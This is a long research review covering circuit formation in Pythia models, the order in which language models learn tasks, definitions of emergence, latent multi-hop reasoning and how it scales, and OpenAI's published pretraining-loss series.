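*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looks for more complicated circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. EleutherAI, Pythia's developer, published 154 saved copies of each model from across 300 billion tokens of training.

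The researchers chose four tasks that small models can learn. In one, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Another tests whether it continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The other two test whether it chooses a pronoun of the right gender and a verb that agrees with its subject.

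To find the circuit for a task, they ran the model on both a normal sentence and an altered one, such as a sentence with the two names swapped. They estimated how much each connection between components affected the answer, then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. The circuit for the "John and Mary" task works roughly like this:

1. Induction heads, and in most models "duplicate-token heads", detect that "John" has already occurred.
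2. "S-inhibition heads" pass this information on, which steers later heads away from "John".
3. "Name-mover heads" copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence, while "copy suppression heads" lower the probability of the repeated name.

Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion. The models learned the tasks at about the time the heads formed. Larger models learned faster only up to a certain size. On the "John and Mary" task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as one with 160 million.

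Loss alone does not easily explain this timing. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.89 for a model with 410 million parameters after 5 billion tokens, and 2.66 for one with 2.8 billion parameters. The smaller model would need about 20 billion tokens to reach 2.66. If the circuit formed at a particular loss, as improvements in some exam scores seem to, the smaller model should need about four times as many tokens to form it. The range of 2 to 8 billion tokens is wide enough to hide a fourfold difference. But the slow learning of the 12-billion-parameter model is evidence against a loss threshold, since that model should have had the lowest loss at any given stage of training.

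Tigges and colleagues suggest that the quantization model could explain the similar timing, because all Pythia models train on the same text and so encounter each skill equally often. But the models also share a batch size and sequence length, so Aoyama and colleagues' formula would also predict that their induction heads form at the same time. Comparing Pythia models with each other therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

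The "John and Mary" algorithm was more stable than the heads that implemented it. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began to act as a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" stopped doing this late in training, just as another head started. Throughout these changes, the importance of each step in the algorithm stayed about the same. The algorithm was also much the same in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest did not use duplicate-token heads.

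### More components or more complexity?

Larger models used more heads and MLPs for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the task about years, 0.72 for the "John and Mary" and verb tasks, and 0.6 for pronouns. Only the correlation for years is statistically significant by the usual standard, because the correlations come from at most six model sizes and would need to be at least about 0.81.

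Even a reliable increase in circuit size would not show that the computation had become more complex. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. The main task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, which is what induction heads do. The researchers searched for circuits in five Pythia models, using words from four frequency levels and a mixed set. Three searches for each combination of model and word set produced 75 circuits.

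The circuits for rare words had more connections than those for common words, and different ones. But connections that the search found at only one frequency level also improved performance at the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most levels achieved at least 99% of the full circuit's performance. Separate searches at the same frequency level also produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many sets of connections that can do the same job. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

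Their figures also show that circuit size does not simply follow the number of parameters. Multiplying the number of possible connections by the share in the circuit gives the last column:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Possible connections | Share in circuit | Connections in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 1,324 | 32.9% | 440 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,400 |
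| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,500 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 10,009 | 9.4% | 940 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,100 |

The circuit in the 1-billion-parameter model has about a quarter as many connections as the one in the 410-million-parameter model. The larger model has fewer but wider layers and heads, so it has fewer possible connections. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different cut-offs for these two models. The 70-million and 1-billion models share one cut-off, and the 160-million and 1.4-billion models share another. In both pairs, the larger model's circuit has more connections but makes up a smaller share of the network.

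I think the evidence favours one mechanism spread over more components. But Makou and colleagues varied the words within each model and did not test whether circuits from models of different sizes were equivalent. They also did not look inside individual components, and a single wide head could be doing more than a narrow one. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models cannot do, may allow more varied algorithms.

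### The order in which models learn tasks

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for regularities in a much larger set of tasks. Their "Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis" is that models learn skills in a stable order, learning simple skills before the combinations that depend on them, even though nobody arranges the training text in that order.

The researchers wrote 91 tasks with definite answers. Of these, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming the capital of Afghanistan. The other 38 combine simple operations, such as translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards. The researchers tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points in training. They counted a task as learned at the first point where accuracy passed 80%.

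They then ranked the tasks by when each model learned them and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged .81 across the 45 pairs of models and ranged from .64 to .93. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came first. Changing letters to upper or lower case came next, followed by plurals and verb forms, then translation, and finally harder tasks and most of the combinations. The order was similar even between models trained on quite different text.

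In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases they learned the combination before one of its parts, and in three they learned it before both. All three involved giving the first letter of a text. A model that learns a combination first can't be relying on its parts in the intended way, unless the test of a part is harder for some unrelated reason. The simple first-letter task may have been harder because it used whole sentences as well as single words.

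The tests were roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so they cannot show the order in which the earliest mechanisms form. In Pythia, induction heads and name-mover heads both appeared before 10 billion tokens of training.

### Why the order depends on the threshold

The agreement between models is much weaker under another definition of learning. Instead of a fixed accuracy, Liu and colleagues tried a fraction of the best accuracy that each model ever reached on the task:

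| A task counts as learned when accuracy reaches | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | .86 | .60 | .96 |
| 80%, at three tests in a row | .79 | .60 | .96 |
| Half of the model's own best | .53 | .09 | .87 |
| 80% of the model's own best | .50 | .08 | .77 |

They suggest that relative thresholds are misleading for weak models. A model that never gets more than 10% of the answers right reaches half its best score at 5%, which may happen early and by luck. Passing a fixed threshold requires real competence, and they think it plausibly marks the point where a circuit for the task has formed.

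But fixed thresholds can also put tasks in an order that doesn't reflect when mechanisms form. Suppose a model's accuracy on two tasks rises linearly from zero between 100 billion and 200 billion training tokens, reaching 100% on one task and 60% on the other. The first passes 50% at 150 billion tokens and the second at 183 billion, even though the model learned them over the same period. If the threshold is instead half of each task's final accuracy, both count as learned at 150 billion. If the second task is harder for every model, a fixed threshold will put the tasks in the same order every time.

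Tasks that a model never learns add to this problem because Liu and colleagues tie them all for last place, so two models that fail the same tasks count as agreeing on their order. I think the results are good evidence that different models become able to do tasks in a similar order. They are weaker evidence about the order in which circuits form, which the researchers did not observe.

### Learning curves from internal representations

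Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity on a task could reveal how its accuracy had developed during training. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model several prompts for each task, and keep only those it answers correctly.
2. Record its internal activity just before it starts to answer, and average this over the prompts. The result is a list of numbers called a function vector, which represents the task.
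3. Measure how close the function vectors of different tasks are to each other.
4. Leave out one combined task, and estimate its accuracy at each point in training from the accuracy of the other tasks at that point, relying most on those with similar function vectors.

The predictions covered 26 combined tasks in nine models. The average R², which here measures how closely the predicted and actual curves rise and fall together, was between .68 and .84. The average error in accuracy was between 7 and 20 percentage points. For translating French into English and writing the result in capitals, one model's predicted curve tracked the actual one almost perfectly, with an R² of .99. In the other direction, from English to French, R² was only .51.

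A prediction can have a high R² and still get the accuracy wrong, because a curve can have the right shape at the wrong height. When the researchers used only the simple tasks to make predictions, R² for the largest model rose slightly, from .84 to .86, but the average error rose from 10 to 24 percentage points. Most learning curves also go upwards, so even curves for unrelated tasks will resemble each other to some extent.

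The method reconstructs learning curves but cannot forecast an ability that the model does not yet have, because it can only make a function vector for a task that the model already gets right at least some of the time. It also needs the accuracy of other tasks throughout training. It does show that tasks with similar internal representations tend to develop together, a link between internal patterns and abilities that the loss curve does not provide.

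### Do sudden gains come with internal changes?

*Probing Representational Emergence in Large Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis at Kennesaw State University, examines whether sudden gains in test scores coincide with changes inside models. It covers eight model families and 27 subjects from the MMLU exam questions. The study trained a linear probe on every layer of each of 37 checkpoints to measure how much information about the task the probe could read from that layer.

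Sharp jumps in scores tended to coincide with changes in the amount of readable information. The information first became readable in a relatively earlier layer but was clearest deeper in the network. Gradual gains had no such broad pattern in the later layers. The relationship was a matter of degree and varied between model families.

The 37 checkpoints span eight families, an average of fewer than five per family, which makes it hard to tell a sudden internal change from a gradual one between two checkpoints. The 27 subjects examined more closely came from screening a larger set of tasks, so they may not be typical. Some connection between scores and probe results is also almost inevitable, because a model that answers correctly must have information about the answer in its last layers, where a probe can often read it. A more informative experiment would alter that information in the middle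 layers and test whether the score fell.

### Legal reasoning at two model sizes

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson makes a much stronger claim, that scale reorganises reasoning in some subjects and leaves it alone in others. Anderson recorded the internal states of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as they wrote out their reasoning on questions about law, science, code and mathematics. One measure is the number of dimensions needed to describe 95% of the variation between states:

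| Subject | Number of questions | Dimensions, 8 billion parameters | Dimensions, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 | 274 |
| Science | 500 | 237 | 235 |
| Code | 164 | 115 | 92 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 | 501 |

Anderson calls the change in law "crystallization", meaning that the larger model has compressed legal reasoning into a simpler, more regular form. The larger model's paths from the start to the end of its legal reasoning pointed in more similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.72 in the smaller model. In code, its states formed more distinct clusters.

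There are several reasons to doubt this interpretation. Anderson acknowledges that two model sizes from one family cannot show whether a change is sudden or gradual. The smaller model is from the Llama 3 release and the larger one from Llama 3.1, so they differ in more than size. The "legal reasoning" task consists of sorting Supreme Court opinions into 14 subject areas. The dimensions in the table describe the model's state at the end of the question, before it has written any reasoning.

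Three of the eight values are exactly 501, which suggests the calculation had an upper limit. If so, the true values could be higher, and the apparent lack of change in mathematics would not show that the true value stayed the same. The differences between subjects may partly reflect the number of questions, because 164 states can vary in at most 163 dimensions. The drop in law from 501 to 274 could still be real, but it needs to be replicated across more model sizes with a consistent training recipe.

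### A stricter standard for emergence

Most papers on language models use "emergence" for a surprising or sudden gain in ability. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that this usage is too loose. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description of the system that still predicts its behavior. For example, engineers can use pressure and density to predict the flow of water without tracking each molecule. The change that makes the simpler description possible does not have to be sudden.

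For a language model, they want evidence of compressed internal descriptions that explain its behaviour without reference to individual parameters. They list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

- a new internal organisation appears as the system grows
- the system reorganises abruptly, as water does when it freezes
- the system uses compressed representations to work better or more efficiently
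- it develops a small set of building blocks for encoding regularities
- what it learns on one task helps it with different ones

Krakauer and colleagues add that training adjusts every part of a language model to fit an enormous amount of human knowledge. A new ability could therefore come from storing more of that knowledge, without any simpler organisation behind it. They find the existing evidence for emergence suggestive but incomplete. In one of their examples, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello seemed to develop an internal model of the board. Later work found that this apparent model might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

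Induction heads meet much of this standard. One short rule describes what they do with any tokens, including random ones, and removing them from small models has the expected effect. They also form abruptly. The description of the "John and Mary" circuit holds regardless of the details, because the same three steps still described the model after individual heads had changed roles. But it is only partial, since other components also contribute to the answer.

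The other findings fall further short. A consistent order of learning is behavioural evidence, which Krakauer and colleagues do not accept as sufficient on its own. Function vectors are compressed descriptions of tasks, but Liu and colleagues used them to predict learning curves, not what the model does with a particular input. The probing thesis measures what information can be read from the model's internal states, whether or not the model uses it. Anderson's result would be the most direct evidence of compression if it held up, but it too lacks a test of whether the model relies on the simpler form.

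Few of these results bear on whether larger models develop an organisation that smaller ones lack. Induction heads form in models with as few as two layers, and when they form during training does not depend on the number of parameters. The "John and Mary" algorithm hardly changes between 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. To show convincingly that larger models are organised differently, researchers would need a task that small models fail, such as a question that requires combining two facts, and a mechanism that they can identify in the large models and show is missing from the small ones.

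## Do larger models reason better without writing out their steps?

The newest models are far better than models from 2024 at combining several facts without writing out their steps. Nobody has shown how much of that improvement comes from more parameters. In controlled experiments, success often depends more on how a model learned the facts than on how large it is. The number of layers should also matter, because a model that answers immediately has to finish one step in its earlier layers before it can start the next in later ones.

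### Two hops and the ways around them

Most research on this subject uses multi-hop questions, whose answers depend on a chain of facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The first hop leads from Johansson to 1984, and the second from 1984 to the United States. The year is the intermediate answer, which connects the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the reply.

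Suppose a model must work out a year to answer a question about a country. It can write the year, "1984", before it answers, which is a simple case of chain of thought. If it has to name the country immediately, it can only work out the year internally, which researchers call latent reasoning.

The model could reply correctly without finding the year. Johansson comes from the United States, so the model has probably read many pages that mention both. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries. Some web page may also have stated the answer to the whole question.

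Evidence of reasoning, as opposed to recall or guesswork, should therefore meet these conditions:

- The model knows each fact separately.
- Its training text did not link the start of the chain to the final answer.
- It cannot guess the answer from only part of the question.
- Changing the intermediate answer inside the model changes the reply to match. Replacing the internal representation of 1984 with that of 1992, for example, should turn "United States" into "Spain".

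### Countries are easy and years are hard

Yang and colleagues built a set of 7,232 questions to meet the first three conditions. They searched about 4.8 billion public documents and dropped every question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document. To catch guesses, they also removed key information from each question, for example by replacing Johansson's name with "the person", and did not count the question if a model still answered correctly. They scored each model only on questions for which it could supply both facts.

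| Intermediate answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are so low because the intermediate answer is a year in 96% of the questions and a country in only 166 of them. A different mix would have given a very different average, so neither 8% nor 80% is a general success rate for latent reasoning.

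A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is. Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well on these questions because training text often presents facts about countries together or already combined. Their search would not have removed this kind of practice at combining facts about countries, since it covered only the starting point and answer of each question.

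Without writing out their steps, larger models did better in every family tested, but not by much. On questions where both models knew the facts, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Knowing more of the individual facts also helped, though how much depended on the type of question. With chain of thought, GPT-4o got 92.8% right, and the gains from size were much larger.

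The training text of most of these models is secret, so the document search is only an approximation. OLMo 7B is an exception, because its developers published all of its training text, in order. Yang and colleagues examined 557 saved copies of this model and found 110 questions for which it gave both facts correctly at some stage and was unlikely to be guessing. It gave the right combined answer at some point on 13 of them, and on 12 of those it had learned the separate facts first. These few successes are hard to explain as recall, because the starting point and the answer never occurred together in the text the model had been trained on.

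When Yang and colleagues repeated the main test on similar questions without the precautions, the average success rate was about three times as high.

### Facts that a model learns separately

Testing models on invented facts is a stricter way to rule out recall. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) gave four existing models further training on facts about fictional people. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay comes from a city called Showing. The researchers then asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

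For 450 such chains, the training text also included the combined question and its answer, which gave the models many examples of how to combine the facts. For another 243, it included only the separate facts. The models learned these facts and could usually combine them with chain of thought. Without chain of thought, all four models did no better than chance, and GPT-4o did no better than Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

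Strict scoring doesn't explain this failure, though it can hide gradual progress, as it does in arithmetic. In the two models where the researchers could measure the loss, it stayed about the same for the correct city as for a city taken at random from another question.

The result changed when only one of the facts was new. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned about Scala's creator in pretraining. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it correctly recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing anything out, whereas a model that combined its facts perfectly would have scored about 65%. Nadia does not exist, so no web page could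 have supplied the answer, which makes this the hardest behavioural evidence for latent reasoning to dispute.

Models also had some success with two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty arises because the intermediate answer has two roles. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output from the fact that Russ's spouse is Hay, but it learns what to do with "Hay" as an input from the fact about where Hay comes from. The internal representation that works for one role may not work for the other. They don't know why facts from pretraining don't have this problem. Perhaps a real thing like Scala occurs in so many facts and roles that the model has formed one representation that works for all of them.

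Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled the pretraining text itself. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a closest friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in text that combined two facts, such as a sentence giving the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend. The rest appeared only in separate biographies. The researchers then asked both kinds of question about people in the second group:

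| Parameters | One fact | Two facts combined |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 93% | 1% |
| 354 million | 94% | 1% |
| 774 million | 94% | 1% |

The best training mix raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for people who had appeared in combined text. For the others, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% under all nine mixes. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts, so even the 76% may be closer to recall than to reasoning.

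They also argue that no number of parameters can make up for missing exposure. That goes beyond their evidence, because their largest model was about a tenth the size of Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B could combine a new fact about Nadia with an old one about Scala, though the old fact may well have appeared in a combined statement during pretraining. Together, the two results suggest that at least one of the facts must have appeared in such a statement during training, but neither experiment tested this.

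### Frontier models in 2026

Models have improved quickly on real facts. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. In a January 2026 test made up of questions like this, always giving the most common answer would have scored less than 5%. The results without chain of thought were:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
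|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Claude Opus 4 also did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so a model can evidently become more capable overall but worse at reasoning without writing out its steps. Lack of knowledge can't explain Opus 4.5's lower score, because it got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing.

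The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that continued with the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler contains no information, but the model can keep computing while processing it. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. The test counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but it could have missed hidden reasoning.

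These questions link facts that few people would think to combine, so recall is unlikely. But nobody searched the training text as Yang and colleagues did, so whether the second condition holds is a matter of judgement.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later went much further. In a set of 24 prompts that each ran at least 20 times, it never did worse than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of the prompts end with the same steps and have the same answer, but start further and further back:

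| The question starts from | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The city of Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

One version of the question starts from Belgrade. The model has to identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. In the other versions, it must first work out that the city is Belgrade. The answer is always the same, so a lucky guess can't explain why accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. However, these are only a few questions, picked because they were instructive, and a model that strongly associates the Danube with Belgrade might skip a step.

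None of this measures the effect of size, because the developers have not published parameter counts for these models, and the models also differ in training text, design and reinforcement learning after pretraining.

### What a second hop costs in parameters

Latent reasoning may need more parameters. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) considers how a transformer might answer questions like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?". It could memorise every combined answer, or it could store each fact once and use the same store for both lookups. The second method can fail because information in a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones. By the time the model has found Bob's mother, it may have passed the layers that hold the facts about bosses. Keeping a second copy of the facts in later layers avoids this problem but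 takes more parameters.

Suppose there are 10,000 people, each with 17 relations (mother, boss and so on) to other people chosen at random. One relation then takes 13.3 bits to store, the base-2 logarithm of 10,000. If models can store about 2 bits per parameter, the three methods need roughly:

| Method | Bits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Store each fact once and reuse it | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
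| Store each fact twice, in earlier and later layers | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| Memorise every two-hop answer | 38 million | 19 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions of this kind and calculated how much information they had learned. Without chain of thought, the method that stores each fact twice fitted the results much better than either alternative. With chain of thought, the models came close to the efficiency of storing each fact once, because a model that has written down the mother's name can start again from its first layer.

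Tests on new questions supported the same conclusion. Without chain of thought, a model could answer an unfamiliar combination only if it had been trained on other questions that used the first fact as a first hop and the second fact as a second hop. Seeing the facts in one-hop questions was not enough. This is consistent with the failures that Balesni and colleagues found with two invented facts, but not with their success with Nadia, whose favourite language had never been part of a two-hop question.

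The factor of two is inferred from how much the models stored, and the inference is not very secure. On one-hop questions the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2, so the baseline was slightly off. The models were also tiny and trained on about 160 billion tokens, more than 10,000 per parameter for even the largest. A model trained on an ordinary number of tokens per parameter may be far from its storage capacity, in which case storing facts twice would not be what limits it.

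Spare capacity does not guarantee that a model will learn the efficient method, either. In another experiment, with only four relations per person, some small models used up their parameters memorising two-hop answers and never learned to combine facts, although combining them would have taken less space.

*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) looked for a scaling law for latent reasoning. The study used knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities joined by relations. If a graph states that A is B's father and B is C's father, a model should be able to work out that A is C's grandfather. The models read part of each graph and then had to choose missing facts of this kind from ten options.

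On a real graph with 14,505 entities and about 310,000 facts, training loss fell steadily as models got larger. Loss on the missing facts fell at first and then rose, whereas a Chinchilla curve only falls. The rise came from overfitting after long training, since 10,000 steps at 1,024 facts per step amount to about 33 passes through a graph of this size. Larger models could match the best result if their training was stopped early enough, but they did not beat it. Each graph therefore had a smallest sufficient model size, beyond which extra parameters did not help.

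That size depended on how hard the graph is to search. Wang and colleagues measure this with

H = n × (log λ + h)

where n is the number of entities. Imagine wandering through the graph in the least predictable way possible. Log λ is the average uncertainty at each step about which entity comes next, and h is the uncertainty about which relation leads there. (λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which entities are linked.) Across their artificial graphs, each additional bit of H required about 124 more parameters. If the search became one bit harder at every entity in a graph of 10,000, the sufficient size would rise by 1.24 million parameters. The real graph fell close to the same line.

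A requirement of 124 parameters per bit equals 0.008 bits per parameter, which is 1/250 of what a model can store in plain facts. The storage and reasoning figures measure different things, so this ratio doesn't show that reasoning takes 250 times as much space. The storage figure counts the random choices used to generate the facts, while H describes random walks through a graph that is already built. Wang and colleagues point out this difference, though they also think the gap partly reflects how much harder reasoning is.

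The missing facts were not in the training text, so the models could not have memorized them. But the nine wrong options were chosen at random, so a model that had learned only what kind of entity belongs in the gap could have ruled out many of them without following the chain.

### Why the number of layers matters

A model must store facts in the right layers as well as store enough of them. To answer the question about Johansson, it has to find 1984 in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up the Olympics. Balesni and colleagues point out that if each fact were in a random layer, two facts would be in the right order half the time. By the same reasoning, three would be in order one time in six, and four one time in 24. A second copy of each fact, also in a random layer, would raise the chance for two facts from 50% to 83%. Real models do not store facts in random layers, but these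 calculations show why longer chains need more layers, more copies or both.

Storing the first facts in earlier layers than the second facts isn't enough by itself. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into roughly the first 12 layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into the next 12, but accuracy without chain of thought stayed at chance.

The Chinchilla formula ignores depth, which matters for this kind of reasoning. Apart from its embeddings, a standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A model with 24 layers and a width of 2,048 and a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,096 therefore both have about 1.2 billion parameters. They could probably store similar numbers of facts, but the shallower one has only six layers in which to find one answer and use it to look up the next.

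In most comparisons, larger models are also deeper. In a later paper of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each and tested them on a simple two-hop question. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model has to give the birth year of one of the second three. This requires no outside knowledge, and guessing among the three years scores 33%.

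All the models could repeat a birth year stated directly in the prompt, with at least 99% accuracy. On the two-hop version, the 1.3- and 3-billion-parameter models stayed within 5 percentage points of guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. This is some of the clearest evidence that scale helps, because all the models were trained on the same text. It doesn't show which aspect of scale helped, because the models with more parameters also had more layers (24, 26 and 32). None of these models had any training beyond pretraining. Claude Opus 4.5, which had extensive further training, could follow three hops perfectly when the prompt contained all the necessary facts and repeated them.

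Allen-Zhu recommends including simple examples of such reasoning early in pretraining, because later training tends to sharpen skills that a model already has. If that works, changing the data could give a model with the same N and D an ability that would otherwise require a larger model.

The effect of filler shows that depth is not the only limit. While a model processes the numbers from 1 to 300, it can do more work in parallel, but a result from layer 20 can still feed only into layer 21 and above, so the longest possible chain of steps stays the same. Filler still raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%, so the model must have had enough layers for many of the questions it had been getting wrong.

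GPT-6 Astra may avoid the limit in another way. It is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends its internal state through the same layers more than once before it answers. On a second pass, a model can use facts stored in layers it has already run, so one copy of each fact could serve for either hop. Looping adds computation without adding parameters, so N no longer determines the compute per token and 6 × N × D underestimates the training compute.

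Looping may not explain Astra's results. OpenAI attributes them to a more intelligent model, not to the loops. Even counting the repeated passes, Astra's depth is reportedly within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet it can follow chains of facts that are several steps longer. The second chance to look up facts could matter more than the added depth, but separating the two effects would require comparing a looped and an ordinary model with the same training.

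### Looking for the intermediate answer

Accuracy cannot show whether a model worked out the intermediate answer, so some researchers have looked for that answer in the model's internal state. Yang and colleagues took the internal state of Mistral 7B at the end of a phrase like "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and inserted it into an unrelated prompt to see whether the model would write "1984". This worked more often when the intermediate answer was a country than when it was a year, in line with the accuracy scores. The results show that the model had often worked out the intermediate answer, but not that it used that answer to reach the final one.

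Johnston and colleagues trained linear probes to find the intermediate person in their small models. The probes did barely better on models that seemed to combine facts than on models that had memorised the answers, even though the two groups behaved quite differently on new questions. The models might hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't read, or they might not work the way their storage suggests.

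Balesni and colleagues tried to train the missing step into Llama 3 8B by rewarding it for representing the intermediate answer in one of its middle layers. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) came closest to meeting the fourth condition when they traced how information flowed from one internal feature to the next in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Balesni and colleagues report that this analysis found some circuits that go through the intermediate answer and others that go directly from the question to the reply. A model may thus reason and recall at the same time, and a larger model could score higher by strengthening either route.

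## How well does pretraining loss track the abilities of frontier models?

Over several years, the pretraining loss of frontier models has fallen as their abilities have grown, but over shorter periods the two have often not changed together. OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025 with little change in loss, largely because of reinforcement learning after pretraining. In 2026 their loss began to fall about seven times faster, but general measures of ability show no matching acceleration.

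### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is a model after pretraining and before any later training. OpenAI scored them all on the same held-out text, which it takes from its own source code and keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values, and the other columns here follow from the definition of loss:

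| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

These values are not comparable with the loss of 1.97 that the corrected Chinchilla formula gives for Chinchilla, because that figure is for different text and a different tokeniser.

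Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a model to predict (or compress) a very large body of text. On this view, reinforcement learning and the tools around a model draw out abilities it gained in pretraining. Loss should then be the best single measure of progress, and Pachocki links particular levels of loss to particular abilities. For instance, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that he associates GPT-3.5's level of loss with the fluent conversation that made the first ChatGPT possible.

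These links were found in models that already existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Du and colleagues' threshold for exam questions has the same weakness. Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is about future models, but "transformative capabilities" is too vague a term to check whether a particular ability appeared as predicted.

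Another problem with the mathematics example is that the model behind the new results presumably had a lot of training after pretraining and wrote long chains of reasoning, neither of which is reflected in the base model's loss.

The series also can't be used to test a Chinchilla-style law, because OpenAI plotted loss against date and has not published how many parameters each model has or how many tokens it was trained on. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, outsiders can't tell how much of a fall in loss came from bigger training runs and how much from better data and training recipes.

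### A sharp break in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 data points. In this fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes an unreleased internal model.

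Going from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, would take less than five months at the recent rate and almost three years at the earlier one.

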